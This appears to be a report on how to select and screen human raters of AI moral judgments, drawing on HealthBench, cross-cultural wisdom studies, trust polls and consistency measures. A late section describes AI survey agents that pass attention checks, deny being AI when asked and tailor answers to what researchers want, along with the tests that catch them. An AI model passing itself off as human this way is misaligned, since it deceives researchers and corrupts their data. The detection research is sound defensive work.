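Beginners in law are less detached. Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, asked 127 students on an introductory law course in Ireland whether people had broken various rules. In one scenario, a king forbids driving above 30 km/h. Some students read that he wanted safer roads, and others that he wanted to amuse himself at his subjects' expense. Acting against a good purpose raised the students' ratings of rule-breaking by about two points on a seven-point scale, but acting against a bad purpose made no significant difference, so the students were doing more than working out what the rule-maker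 wanted. In further experiments, people kept closer to the wording when they had to wait before answering than when they had to hurry, so some of what looks like legal skill may come from taking time.

Hannikainen and colleagues also tested why people might read rules this way. Two players in a game kept closer to a rule's wording when they were rewarded for giving the same verdict but could not communicate. People who disagree about right and wrong can often still agree about what a sentence means. That agreement is valuable in a legal system, and it would probably also raise lawyers' kappa if they worked as raters, though not necessarily their accuracy.

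A developer's principle might forbid a model to help users tell a vulnerable person anything untrue. A dying man's daughter asks for help inventing an excuse so that her uncle's visit will surprise her father. The man's son asks for a cheerful letter, true in every line, to keep his father's mind off the business until he has signed the new will. A rater who kept strictly to the principle's wording would fail a reply that helped the daughter and pass one that helped the son. Such strict reading is useful for rules that a developer wants followed to the letter, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons. It suits Anthropic's constitution less well because most of that document relies on Claude's judgment.

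Lawyers can interpret a rule by its purpose when they have to. Flanagan and colleagues describe an Australian who applied for Irish citizenship, which required a year's "continuous residence". In 2019 the High Court held that even a day trip abroad would break the year. The Court of Appeal called this reading "overly literal" and allowed up to six weeks of foreign travel. A developer could therefore tell lawyers whether to read a rule literally or by its purpose, and use cases like the daughter's and the son's to check whether they follow the instruction.

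### How physicians grade a chatbot

An early system called MedEthEx learned from a single medical ethicist. As *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains, the ethicist considered cases such as a patient who refuses treatment, scored each possible response on four moral duties, and said which response was right. The system then looked for a rule that fitted all her answers. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, because it needed one definite answer for each case.

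According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a set of 5,000 conversations about health. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging replies, with a median of 11 per conversation, and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. The AI model GPT-4.1 decides which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the points the reply earns divided by the most it could earn.

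For example, suppose the daughter writes that her father has been confused since he started a stronger painkiller last night. A physician might write these criteria (they are invented):

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells her to call his care team now | +9 | Yes |
| Asks whether he is breathing slowly or is hard to wake | +6 | No |
| Explains that opioids can cause confusion | +5 | Yes |
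| Tells her to stop the drug without asking anyone | −8 | Yes |

score = (9 + 5 − 8) / (9 + 6 + 5) = 6 / 20 = 30%

The third criterion is factual, and a pharmacologist could check it. The others are normative because they state what a good adviser ought to do, but hardly anyone would dispute them. The point values are also normative, and people could reasonably disagree about them. Someone who thinks pain relief matters more than a clear head in the last two weeks of life might want a larger penalty for stopping the drug.

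To find out how far physicians agree, OpenAI had them judge whether replies met 34 standard criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. In 22.5% of cases the physicians were split. Nearly all cases had two graders, and 77% of all judgments were "met", so we can estimate kappa roughly by pooling the criteria:

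agreement expected by chance = 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.646
κ = (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) = 0.36

This is only slightly higher than the 0.30 for people choosing between actions in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, even though the physicians had a written criterion to apply. OpenAI's figures for agreement between physicians, 55% to 75%, are lower than the 77.5% used here. They probably come from a measure that gives the rarer verdict, "not met", as much weight as "met".

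The physicians' disagreement depended mostly on the particular case, not on some of them being harsher or more lenient graders. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in judgments, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual graders, the rate of disagreement fell by 0.06 percentage points.

Missing information mattered more than medical uncertainty. Physicians had separately labelled some of the conversations according to what made them uncertain:

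| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that developers could reduce disagreement by filling such gaps. This is plausible, but nobody tested it by adding the missing facts to the same conversations, and the labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may arise because the same physician would grade a case differently on another occasion. No physician graded the same case twice, so this could not be checked, but in a study of borderline breast biopsies, pathologists who saw the same slide again repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

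Borgohain and Mariathas also had three AI models sort the criteria into factual, procedural and normative ones. The models classified between 71% and 91% of the criteria as normative, so the category is unclear. Physicians disagreed only very slightly more about the more normative criteria. This is weak evidence against Veatch, because none of HealthBench's seven themes is medical ethics. Physicians who agree that a reply should send someone with chest pain to hospital may still disagree about Mrs Ludford's ventilator.

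Newer tests follow a similar design. HealthBench Professional, described in *InclusionMed* (2026), has 525 conversations in which clinicians ask for help with their own work, and physicians again wrote the criteria. PhysicianBench gives AI agents 100 tasks involving patients' electronic records. Some of its 670 checkpoints are almost purely factual, because a program can verify whether the record ended up correct, while others assess the agent's reasoning. A Chinese test, *ClinConsensus* (2026), has 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each, and a reply scores zero unless it meets enough of them to reach a threshold based on physicians' judgments. Choosing that threshold is a normative decision about how incomplete a medical answer can be before it is worthless.

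Professions outside medicine have less data of this kind. Lawyers and social workers are among the 44 occupations in OpenAI's GDPval (2025), in which practitioners compare work by models with work by people, without knowing which is which. This is closer to ordinary preference rating than to HealthBench, so when a social worker chooses between two care plans, we can't tell whether she relied on her knowledge of the benefits system or on a view about when to take a child from its parents.

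### What outsiders miss

Defenders of practitioners can accept Veatch's distinction and still think he underestimated how much moral questions depend on technical ones. Shapin (1995), in *Trust, Honesty, and the Authority of Science*, observes that many ethical choices now require so much technical knowledge that few laypeople can address them competently. He adds that people are about as uneasy about letting scientists make such choices as about excusing scientists from all responsibility.

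The daughter's problem looks different to people who have seen similar ones. A hospice nurse would know that many patients become confused in their last days, so if the daughter waits until next week to tell her father, she may lose the chance. An insolvency lawyer would ask whether he had personally guaranteed the firm's debts. If he had, his creditors may have to be paid before anyone named in the will, and there may be no money left for the son to scheme for. A social worker would see possible financial abuse in a son who hurries a dying man into signing a will, and may have a duty to report it. All three have probably met families who assumed a father suspected nothing even though he kept asking about his business.

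As with ethics consultants, much of this knowledge can go into a scoring guide for other people to apply. The nurse could add "asks whether he is still lucid", but her experience gives her less authority to decide whether that item should be worth more points than respecting the daughter's wish to wait.

Some practitioners would reply that their skill is noticing what matters in a particular case, and that they can't write all of it down. In *How prehospital emergency personnel manage ethical challenges*, a member of an emergency team says that he relies on gut feeling to judge whether a patient is competent to make decisions. He may well be good at it, since he meets confused people all the time. But his feeling combines an observation, such as that the patient doesn't know what day it is, with a judgment about how confused a patient must be before others may overrule them. Experience gives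 him little feedback on that judgment, though it can correct his observations.

A developer could measure how much practitioners' values affect a test like HealthBench by keeping the physicians' criteria and asking patients to decide how many points each is worth. If the models still ranked in the same order, the physicians' values would have made little practical difference. If the order changed, the developer would have to choose between the two sets of points, and the physicians' medical knowledge would not be enough reason to prefer theirs.

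## Do cultures agree on who is wise or has moral authority?

People in very different societies broadly agree on what makes someone seem wise. Above all, they look for a person who thinks carefully before acting. This agreement helps a developer whose raters come from one country and whose users come from many, but it doesn't show whose moral advice those users will accept. Americans, for example, trust nurses far more than judges or clergy.

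### Ten people facing a hard choice

Psychologists had reason to expect disagreement. Some cultures encourage people to see themselves as independent, and might admire analysis. Others put relationships first, and might admire sensitivity to other people's feelings. Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*, tested this with 2,707 people. (The title counts twelve countries, but the table of samples lists eleven.)

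Participants considered ten people, including themselves, trying to make a difficult choice with no clear right answer. The others were a scientist, a doctor, a schoolteacher, a politician, a religious person, a fair person, and people aged 12, 45 and 75. Each participant compared one of the ten, chosen at random, with the other nine on 19 characteristics. For example, a participant might judge whether the doctor was more likely than the teacher to "think logically". The full version required 9 × 19 = 171 comparisons. Participants then rated how wise each person was.

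The answers revealed two dimensions. Reflective orientation covers thinking before acting, thinking logically and in many ways, controlling one's emotions and applying past experience. Socio-emotional awareness covers caring about others' feelings, considering their perspectives, being aware of one's own emotions and recognizing that one might be wrong.

Both dimensions appeared in all eight regions the researchers compared, but three characteristics related to them differently from place to place. In China, considering someone else's perspective was associated with socio-emotional awareness and slightly negatively with reflection, whereas in India it was associated with reflection and almost unrelated to socio-emotional awareness. Perspective-taking is one of the five parts of the SWIS, so a developer using the scale in both countries might select for somewhat different qualities in each.

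The regions agreed closely on which kinds of people are reflective. The ten people's positions on this dimension correlated at 0.97 on average between regions, compared with 0.81 for socio-emotional awareness. Across regions, the doctor and the scientist seemed the most reflective, while the fair person and the teacher seemed the most attentive to others. The 75-year-old did well on both dimensions, and the child came last on both in every region. A doctor therefore seems thoughtful almost everywhere, but how caring she seems may depend more on the country. Rudnev and colleagues suggest that local norms govern how people show care more than how they use logic, but they present this as a guess made after seeing the results.

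Participants considered themselves both more reflective and more socio-emotionally aware than the religious person, which was not true of the teacher, the fair person or the 75-year-old. This result is averaged over all regions and may hide differences between them. Religion was quite or very important to 80% of the Moroccan participants but only 22% of the North Americans.

### Does warmth make someone seem wise?

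Reflection mattered more than warmth. If R is how reflective someone seems and S is how socio-emotionally aware, both measured from the average, the study's estimates give:

perceived wisdom = 0.51 × R − 0.15 × S + 0.09 × R × S

effect of one more unit of S = −0.15 + 0.09 × R

Seeming more caring lowers a person's perceived wisdom by 0.15 if they seem average in reflectiveness (R = 0), but raises it by 0.03 if they seem highly reflective (R = 2).

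Participants generally gave higher wisdom ratings to people who seemed more socio-emotionally aware (r = 0.23), because people who seemed caring usually seemed reflective too. But when two people seemed equally reflective, participants tended to rate the more caring one as less wise. For example, they thought the scientist and the teacher were about equally reflective and the teacher was more caring, yet they rated the scientist as wiser.

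The negative effect of seeming caring on ratings of wisdom was significant in India, China, South Africa, Slovakia, and Japan and South Korea combined, but not in North America, South America or Morocco. If Western cultures were the ones that discount warmth, the effect should have been strongest in North America. People may also want qualities in an adviser that the word "wise" doesn't capture. When participants rated how "understanding" each person was, seeming caring raised the ratings in four of the eight regions, including China and North America.

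The method may exaggerate the agreement. The researchers chose both the people and the characteristics, so participants couldn't nominate their own examples, such as Confucius or a grandmother. Everyone filled in the same questionnaire, which can make answers look more alike than people's own descriptions would. The participants in the United States, Canada, Ecuador and Peru were all university students. The researchers also left stepping back and letting a situation unfold out of the main analysis, partly because this characteristic had little connection with either dimension, although many Daoists would consider it central to wisdom. Some earlier studies of how people define wisdom found that Westerners emphasise thinking more than other people do, while others found that Westerners emphasise social and emotional qualities as well.

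### Growing older in Michigan and Tokyo

Even if people in two countries mean much the same thing by wisdom, the kinds of people who reason wisely may differ between them. Grossmann, Karasawa and Izumi (2012), in *Aging and Wisdom*, interviewed random samples of 225 adults in Michigan and 186 in the Tokyo area, aged 25 to 75. In one session, participants read newspaper articles about conflicts between groups, such as a dispute among residents of a poor Pacific island over letting foreign companies drill for oil. In another, they read real letters to an advice columnist about quarrels between siblings, friends and spouses. After each text, they said what they thought would happen next and why, and coders scored their answers for wise reasoning.

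Older Americans reasoned more wisely than younger ones. Among Americans, age correlated with wisdom scores at 0.53 for conflicts between groups and 0.24 for personal conflicts. In Japan the correlations were near zero, at −0.01 and −0.06. Younger Japanese adults scored higher than younger Americans on both kinds of conflict. Among older adults, Americans scored higher on conflicts between groups, while the Japanese still scored higher on personal conflicts, but by less than the younger Japanese did.

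Grossmann and colleagues had expected this pattern because they thought Japanese children learn early to preserve harmony, while Americans have more open conflicts and keep learning from them. That is plausible, but the scoring may also contribute to the difference. Participants earned credit for expecting a compromise and for predicting that the conflict would be resolved. Someone raised to preserve harmony may routinely expect both, and may be right about how conflicts end where she lives.

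The American evidence for including older raters, which was already mixed, therefore doesn't carry over to Japan.

Averages for whole countries are hard to interpret. In their research on awe and wise reasoning, Cheng and colleagues found that Chinese participants averaged 4.02 out of 5 on wise reasoning and Americans 3.67, but the scale only partly met the statistical conditions for comparing the two. Wise reasoning can also vary within a country. *Southerners Are Wiser Than Northerners Regarding Interpersonal Conflicts in China* (Wei and Wang, 2020) surveyed 487 people from 25 provinces. People from the rice-farming south reported wiser reasoning about conflicts with friends and at work than people from the wheat-farming north. A measure of "loyalty/nepotism" statistically accounted for the link with rice farming. Loyalty can help a person settle a quarrel with a friend, but favouring people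 close to you is a fault in a rater.

### Whose advice do people want?

People may recognise wisdom in others and still prefer to decide for themselves. Grossmann, Rudnev and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making preferences for intuition, deliberation, friends or crowds*, gave everyday dilemmas to 3,517 adults in 12 countries, including members of two Indigenous communities in the Amazon. In one dilemma, José can buy his family either an orchard or a herd of animals. In another, Marcos must decide whether to help a neighbour prepare his field, although his own harvest will suffer. Participants chose among four ways of deciding. The table gives the lowest and highest share in any sample in the study's first stage:

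| Way of deciding | Would use it themselves | Considered it the wisest |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking it through alone | 37% to 60% | 36% to 61% |
| Following a gut feeling | 23% to 40% | 15% to 36% |
| Following friends' advice | 9% to 22% | 9% to 19% |
| Following the most common advice from strangers online | 2% to 12% | 3% to 16% |

Most people in every sample preferred to rely on themselves, from 69% in China to 87% in Slovakia. The wording encouraged this result, because it described someone who would follow her friends' advice even if it went against her own reasoning and gut feeling, which few people would call wise. When the researchers removed this condition in a later stage, 72% still preferred to rely on themselves. But no option described asking friends and then making up one's own mind, as many people do.

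Advice was more popular in samples where people described themselves mainly through their relationships, but no sample had a majority who preferred it. Differences between samples accounted for only 3% of the variation in people's preferences, while differences between individuals accounted for 20%. Participants also expected their compatriots to ask friends for advice about as often as to think alone or follow their gut. Someone who tells a developer that "people here ask their friends" may therefore be describing a custom that most people there wouldn't choose for themselves.

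People wanted advice least on questions with a moral side. About 24% preferred advice in dilemmas like José's, between two attractive options, compared with 8.5% in dilemmas like Marcos's, between one's own interests and someone else's. Grossmann and colleagues think reputation plays a part, since a man who asks his friends whether he really has to help his neighbour may look selfish. If so, people might be more willing to ask an AI assistant such questions, because they can do it in private, though the researchers did not ask about AI.

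Preferring to decide alone doesn't make it the best way to decide. In the University of Waterloo's *People disregard advice when making tough decisions*, Grossmann says he thinks people may decide most wisely when they share their reflections with others. Still, the results suggest that many users in all these countries would prefer an assistant that helped the daughter think about her father's questions to one that told her what to do. The least popular option was relying on the most common answer among strangers, which is roughly what a developer collects from a paid crowd.

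### Whom do Americans trust?

Every year the polling company Gallup asks Americans to rate the honesty and ethical standards of various professions. The figures below show the share who answered "high" or "very high". They come mainly from Gallup's *Americans' Ratings of U.S. Professions Stay Historically Low*, which covers the December 2024 poll, and *Nurses Continue to Lead in Honesty and Ethics Ratings*, which covers the poll a year later. The latest figure for clergy is from Good Faith Media's *Survey Finds Americans’ Trust in Clergy Is at an All-Time Low* (2026).

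| Profession | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 76% | 75% |
| Medical doctors | 53% | 57% |
| Clergy | 30% | 27% |
| Judges | 28% | not asked |

Low ratings for judges and clergy don't amount to widespread distrust. In 2024, 43% of people rated judges' standards as average and 26% rated them as low or very low (Gallup, 2024). For clergy in 2025, the shares were 48% and 18%.

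Trust is poor evidence of good judgment. Judges' rating fell by ten points between 2021 and 2024, but judges probably didn't become that much less honest in three years. Gallup suggests that the Supreme Court's 2022 decision on abortion and the legal cases against Donald Trump could explain the decline, and most judges had no part in either. The rating for clergy has fallen since the 2000s, when it averaged 56%. Gallup attributes this partly to the growing number of Americans who aren't religious and partly to the Catholic Church's abuse scandals. The scandals are a good reason to think less of the bishops who hid abuse, but they are little evidence of how a Methodist minister would advise the daughter. Gallup's question is also about honesty and ethical standards, and an honest adviser can still misjudge a hard case.

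Judging by these ratings, Americans would probably be more comfortable if nurses had helped write a model's principles than if judges had. But the choice would not please both parties equally. Republicans rate clergy 15 points higher than Democrats do, while Democrats rate nurses 17 points higher and doctors 16 points higher. These figures apply only to the United States. Courts and religious leaders have a very different standing in some other countries, so a developer with users in Morocco or South Korea would have to ask people there.

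### A panel chosen in one country

Suppose a developer in Michigan recruits raters whose neighbours consider them wise, and the daughter lives in a country where the father's elder brother is expected to speak for the family. One reply calmly sets out the considerations and says the decision is hers. Another first acknowledges her grief, then suggests she ask her uncle how to break the news. The raters might prefer the first reply because it is better reasoned. Her family might find it cold and wonder why it ignores the one person with the standing to decide.

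Raters in every region treated reflection as central to wisdom. Among equally reflective people, raters in some regions judged the warmer ones less wise, and most of those regions were outside the West. There is therefore little evidence that Western raters will reward detachment where other people expect warmth. But participants were rating imaginary people, and someone who admires calm in a scientist may still want comfort when their own father is dying.

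The worry about elders is largely untested. The study of advice did not offer an elder, a priest or an expert as a source, so it didn't measure how many people would defer to one. People in some places do expect such deference. Rudnev and colleagues focused their humility questions for Honduran villages on disagreements between peers because norms in traditional societies often forbid people to question a superior. In the daughter's case, an assistant could ask how her family makes decisions like this one, which would be safer than guessing from her country because people within a country differ so much.

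Agreement about who is wise also doesn't guarantee agreement about what is right, as the Muslim jurists' opposite rulings on donor sperm show. A developer could ask people nominated as wise in several countries to rank the same replies to the daughter, to find out how much the choice of country matters. If the panels ranked the replies similarly, recruiting in one country would do little harm on questions like hers. If they didn't, their reasons would show whether they disagreed about tone, about the uncle's role, or about whether a dying man should hear bad news at all.

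## How could moral raters be screened?

A developer can screen applicants by looking at their credentials, giving them a questionnaire, setting them trial cases, or checking whether they treat like cases alike. Trial cases and consistency checks are the most promising because they test the work raters would do. But neither can show that a rater's moral views are right, and applicants can now use an AI system to write their answers.

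### Four filters

| Filter | Cost | What a pass suggests | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Quick to check, but qualified people charge more | The applicant knows certain facts and rules | Says little about judgment outside the profession |
| Questionnaire | A few minutes per applicant | The applicant describes herself as reflective | Easy to fake |
| Work sample | Hours of applicants' and graders' time | The applicant notices what matters in a case | Graders may reward people who share their views |
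| Consistency checks | Cheap once someone has written the cases | The applicant applies a stable standard | The standard may be a bad one |

Credentials are useful when a reply depends on technical facts. A pharmacist can say whether a new painkiller might explain the father's confusion. But graduate training in philosophy did not protect people from framing effects, and ethics consultants disagreed about most of the cases in the 1993 survey.

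Questionnaires are a poor way to screen applicants for a paid job. In research on the SWIS, scores were almost unrelated to impression management, but those participants had nothing to gain from looking wise. An applicant who wants the job can tell that she should claim to have considered the other person's perspective.

In a work sample, applicants choose one reply from each pair and write their reasons. The developer can then see who noticed that the father keeps asking about his business. If 200 applicants each spend an hour on this and two graders each spend 15 minutes on every applicant's answers, the developer pays for 300 hours of work. Graders should probably give only a pass or a fail, because ethics consultants who graded written consultations did worse on a finer scale.

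### Repeats, changed details and swapped parties

A developer can check a rater's consistency without knowing the right answers. It can show her the same case twice, some days apart and mixed in with others, and count how often her verdict changes. It can also change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as whether the father sold furniture or carpets, or which reply appears on the left. Or it can swap the parties. If a rater condemned the son's plan to have the will signed before anyone mentions the bankruptcy, she should also condemn it when the daughter proposes it and her brother objects.

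Somebody still has to decide which details are irrelevant, and that can be a moral question. For example, a rater who thinks an eldest son has special duties to his father won't agree that brother and sister are interchangeable.

Random wavering can also look like bias. Suppose a rater changes her verdict on 3 of 20 cases when she sees them again unchanged, and on 9 of 20 when the only change is a dishonest politician's party. She seems to favour one party, but chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. Researchers who study judges can avoid this by pooling many people's answers, but a developer deciding whether to accept or reject one person needs many more pairs of cases.

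### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

A rater can be perfectly consistent by giving every reply the same score, so a developer should also check that she distinguishes between replies. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index, which David Weiss and James Shanteau presented in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), measures both:

CWS = discrimination between cases / inconsistency on the same case

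In practice, the top of the fraction is usually the mean square between cases, which grows as a rater's average scores for different cases spread out. The bottom is the mean square within repeats, which grows as her scores for the same case differ. Here three invented raters score three replies from 1 to 10, twice each:

| Reply | Ruth | Omar | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps the son hide the bankruptcy until his father signs | 1, 2 | 6, 3 | 8, 7 |
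| Orders the daughter to tell her father tonight | 5, 4 | 3, 6 | 1, 2 |
| Asks what he has said and explains why he needs the facts | 7, 8 | 6, 9 | 4, 5 |

Ruth's averages for the three replies are 1.5, 4.5 and 7.5, and her overall average is 4.5. Each of her six scores is 0.5 away from her average for the same reply.

discrimination = 2 × [(−3)² + 0² + 3²] / (3 − 1) = 18
inconsistency = 6 × 0.5² / 3 = 0.5
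CWS = 18 / 0.5 = 36

Omar's scores give 6 / 4.5 = 1.3. In a long test, someone who scored at random would get about 1. Lena also gets 36, even though she prefers the reply that helps the son. Perhaps she gives the most points to the longest reply. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009) acknowledge in *Criteria for performance evaluation* that a high CWS doesn't guarantee that someone did a task correctly, although anyone who does it well will have one.

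They tested the index on tasks with known answers. Twenty students did sums in their heads, and 12 experienced golfers putted towards a target. The ranking by CWS correlated with the ranking by accuracy at 0.46 for the students and 0.68 for the golfers. Ranking people by how close they came to the group's average answer worked better, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.89. But that method assumes the group is roughly right, and a developer doesn't know whether that is true of moral raters.

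The CWS index has also failed to identify experts. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather-related scenarios. The three groups' scores did not differ significantly, and flight experience made no difference.

Repeating cases also creates practical problems. A rater who remembers her first answers will look more consistent than she is, and if she repeats every score exactly, the index can't be calculated because its denominator is zero. The index therefore seems more useful for rejecting people like Omar than for ranking those who do well.

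### What one wisdom score can predict

Suppose a developer uses the SWIS anyway and hires the tenth of applicants with the highest scores for one conflict. If scores follow a normal distribution, the cut-off is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. The average of those who pass is the height of the normal curve at that point, divided by the share who pass:

average score of those hired = 0.1755 / 0.10 = 1.75 standard deviations

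Brienza and colleagues found that the same person's scores for two different conflicts correlated at 0.29, so on a new conflict we should expect:

0.29 × 1.75 = 0.51 standard deviations

Based on the averages and spreads in that study, the people hired would score about 4.3 out of 5 on the conflict used to select them and 3.4 on the next one, where people in general average 3.0. Only about 21% of them would score in the top tenth again, compared with 10% if the first score had no predictive value.

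Averaging several conflicts helps. Rearranging the Spearman-Brown formula gives the number of conflicts, k, needed for a reliability of 0.80:

k = 0.80 × (1 − 0.29) / [0.29 × (1 − 0.80)] = 9.8

The developer would need each applicant to describe about ten conflicts. Participants in the study received £2.50 for 25 minutes, in which they described two conflicts and answered some other questions. At that rate, ten conflicts could take up to about two hours and cost about £12.50 per applicant. Even then, the top tenth of applicants would score only about 0.85 standard deviations above average on a new conflict, because people reason differently from one conflict to the next.

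To calculate these figures, we assumed that scores are normally distributed, which is reasonable because Brienza and colleagues found roughly symmetric distributions. We also assumed that any two conflicts correlate equally and that applicants vary as much as the 300 participants, most of whom lived in Britain, Ireland or North America. If we use the correlation of 0.48 from the researchers' two-year follow-up, which may be too high, the top tenth keep an advantage of 0.84 standard deviations and five conflicts are enough. The assumption most likely to fail is that applicants answer as honestly as volunteers. The advantage is also in self-reported reasoning, which is only weakly related to the reasoning that trained coders observe.

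### Prompting every rater to reflect

If people reason wisely in some situations but not others, a developer could try to change the situation instead of choosing the people. Rudnev and colleagues found that most of the variation in Americans' intellectual humility was within individuals, even after correcting for measurement error. That leaves plenty of room for improvement, but it doesn't show that a prompt can improve people's reasoning. Some of the variation depended on whom people were arguing with, which a developer can't change.

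Raters could be prompted, before they choose, to consider how the case looks to everyone affected and what fact would change their minds. In the experiment on immigration, a short exercise of this kind raised SWIS scores by 0.34 points. Hiring the top tenth of applicants on one report would give an expected gain of about 0.41 points on the next conflict, but would mean turning away the other nine-tenths. This comparison favors the exercise, because its questions resembled the scale. Thinking in the third person is less promising, since raters already judge other people's problems.

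*Label from Somewhere*, the closest evidence from rating work, shows that explaining their judgments changed how crowd workers thought, but not that it improved their ratings. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, instructions to reflect did not reduce framing effects. A developer could test such prompts cheaply by giving them to a random half of its raters and comparing how often each half changes its verdicts when an irrelevant detail changes. Prompts that don't help would waste money, since an extra 30 seconds on each of 50,000 comparisons adds about 417 hours of rating time.

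### How developers have chosen raters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI selected about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Applicants flagged sensitive text, ranked replies and wrote answers to delicate requests. They also named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to judge sensitive speech. OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement with its own researchers on the flags and rankings, and a score of 6 out of 7 on the written answers.

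The screening test was a sensible work sample, but it favoured people who agreed with the researchers. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers without giving them the test. Members of that group agreed with one another about 77% of the time, compared with 73% among the screened contractors. This gives no sign that the test produced a more consistent group, though the comparison wasn't designed as a trial of the screening, and higher agreement wouldn't prove better judgment.

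In 2025, HealthBench, GDPval and *MoReBench* chose people by profession or training, and Anthropic has found some of its religious advisers through personal contacts. A medical licence is a good reason to trust a doctor's view of opioids, but it doesn't show whether she would judge the son's plan differently if his sister had proposed it.

### When the applicant is an AI

A rater who asks a chatbot which reply is better gives the developer a model's opinion when the developer paid for a human's. This is harder to spot than older forms of cheating, which could be caught through irrelevant answers that a current model would not give. Rudnev and colleagues, for example, discarded 280 of 637 online recruits in one sample and 298 of 534 in another, mostly because of answers such as "Good study" to a question about who had disagreed with them.

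Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that read each question, kept to an invented identity and typed with plausible errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. When told to type 17 if it was human and the first five digits of pi if it was a language model, it always typed 17. It also gave consistent answers to a questionnaire about enjoyment of thinking, including the reverse-scored statements, so such statements can expose people who agree with everything but not AI systems. The respondent could also infer what a researcher hoped to find and answer to match, so a similar system could probably work out what a screener wants to hear. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) cites further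 evidence that AI agents pass ordinary attention checks as well as typical participants do.

Researchers dispute how often this happens. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), research funded by Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but 16% of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood turned down an invitation to take part, and objects that outsiders can't examine Prolific's detection tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) think Westwood and others overstate the problem. One of these five researchers works for Prolific, and another used to advise it.

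Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first tried their tests for AI agents on 211 people surveyed in person. Only 2.4% failed at least one of the five best tests. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that uses Mechanical Turk. Some of these failures may have come from people who pasted in text or looked up answers. The most effective test flagged responses typed with too few keystrokes or an unnaturally even rhythm. Other tests used hidden instructions that only an AI system would read, or questions that AI systems can answer but people usually can't.

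These tests caught every agent that worked alone and whose designer did not know the tests. When a person helped the commercial agent Atlas, a third of its attempts went undetected. One agent, whose designer knew the tests, was never caught. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Using it on surveys would lose money, but using it on a screening test could be worthwhile, because passing one could bring a rater weeks of paid work.

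Partial use of AI is harder to detect. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, though some may not have used AI. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that detectors could recognise answers written entirely by AI, did worse on human answers that AI had revised, and did little better than chance when an agent with an invented identity completed the survey. Combining four cues from all of a respondent's answers raised the detection score for such agents from 0.61 to 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These detectors may have done worse than tests that track typing because they worked from the answers.

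All of this research is about surveys. Raters with long contracts have more to lose if a developer catches them using a chatbot, but they also have more tedious work to give it.

### Who gets through?

Screening changes the mix of people who judge, sometimes in ways the developer didn't intend. The way older open-mindedness questions use the word "beliefs", for example, can count against religious applicants. In Brienza and colleagues' North American samples, women reported slightly wiser reasoning than men on the SWIS, and scores fell with age until about 45 and then rose. White participants scored a little higher than Black participants, but that comparison was exploratory and only just reached significance (p = 0.048).

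A strict cut-off magnifies small differences like these. The gap between men and women was about a tenth of a standard deviation, which hardly matters when comparing two individuals. But if a developer hired only the top 10% of scorers, women would pass nearly 20% more often than men.

Coaching is another problem. Once applicants share the trial cases online, a good answer may show only that someone has read the cases beforehand. Applicants can also learn to mention uncertainty and other people's perspectives in every answer, whether or not these affect their verdict. It helps to use new cases, and to ask about a changed version of a case that the applicant hasn't seen.

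Rewarding agreement with the screener may do the most harm, because it looks like success. Suppose 60% of sensible applicants share the screener's view on assisted dying. If the test includes many cases on assisted dying and requires 75% agreement, most of the other 40% will fail. The remaining raters will have a higher kappa, and the developer may conclude that it has found better judges when it has only removed one side of a dispute. The developer can avoid this by requiring particular verdicts only on clear cases, such as the son's plan. On disputed cases, graders with different views should assess the applicants' reasons instead, since people tend to find arguments for their own side more convincing.

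### A specimen protocol

A developer hiring 40 raters for everyday moral questions might proceed as follows. The numbers are illustrative, and no one has tested the protocol as a whole.

| Step | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|
| 1. Require credentials only for cases that depend on technical facts | Indirect: professionals know relevant facts, but their own values also affect their decisions |
| 2. Look for AI use with several tests, including typing patterns, and change the tests often | Good for online surveys, untested on long-term raters |
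| 3. Set 12 trial cases with written reasons, half clear and half disputed, and have two graders with different views mark them pass or fail | Partial: ethics consultants grade more reliably on a coarse scale |
| 4. Discuss one case with each finalist by video, and change a fact during the conversation | None: a plausible way to check that the reasons are the applicant's own |
| 5. During a paid trial month, repeat 40 cases and change irrelevant details or swap the parties in 40 more | Mixed: CWS tracked accuracy in arithmetic and golf, but did not separate pilots from geography students |
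| 6. Do not use a wisdom questionnaire as a cut-off | Fairly good: one report predicts the next one poorly |
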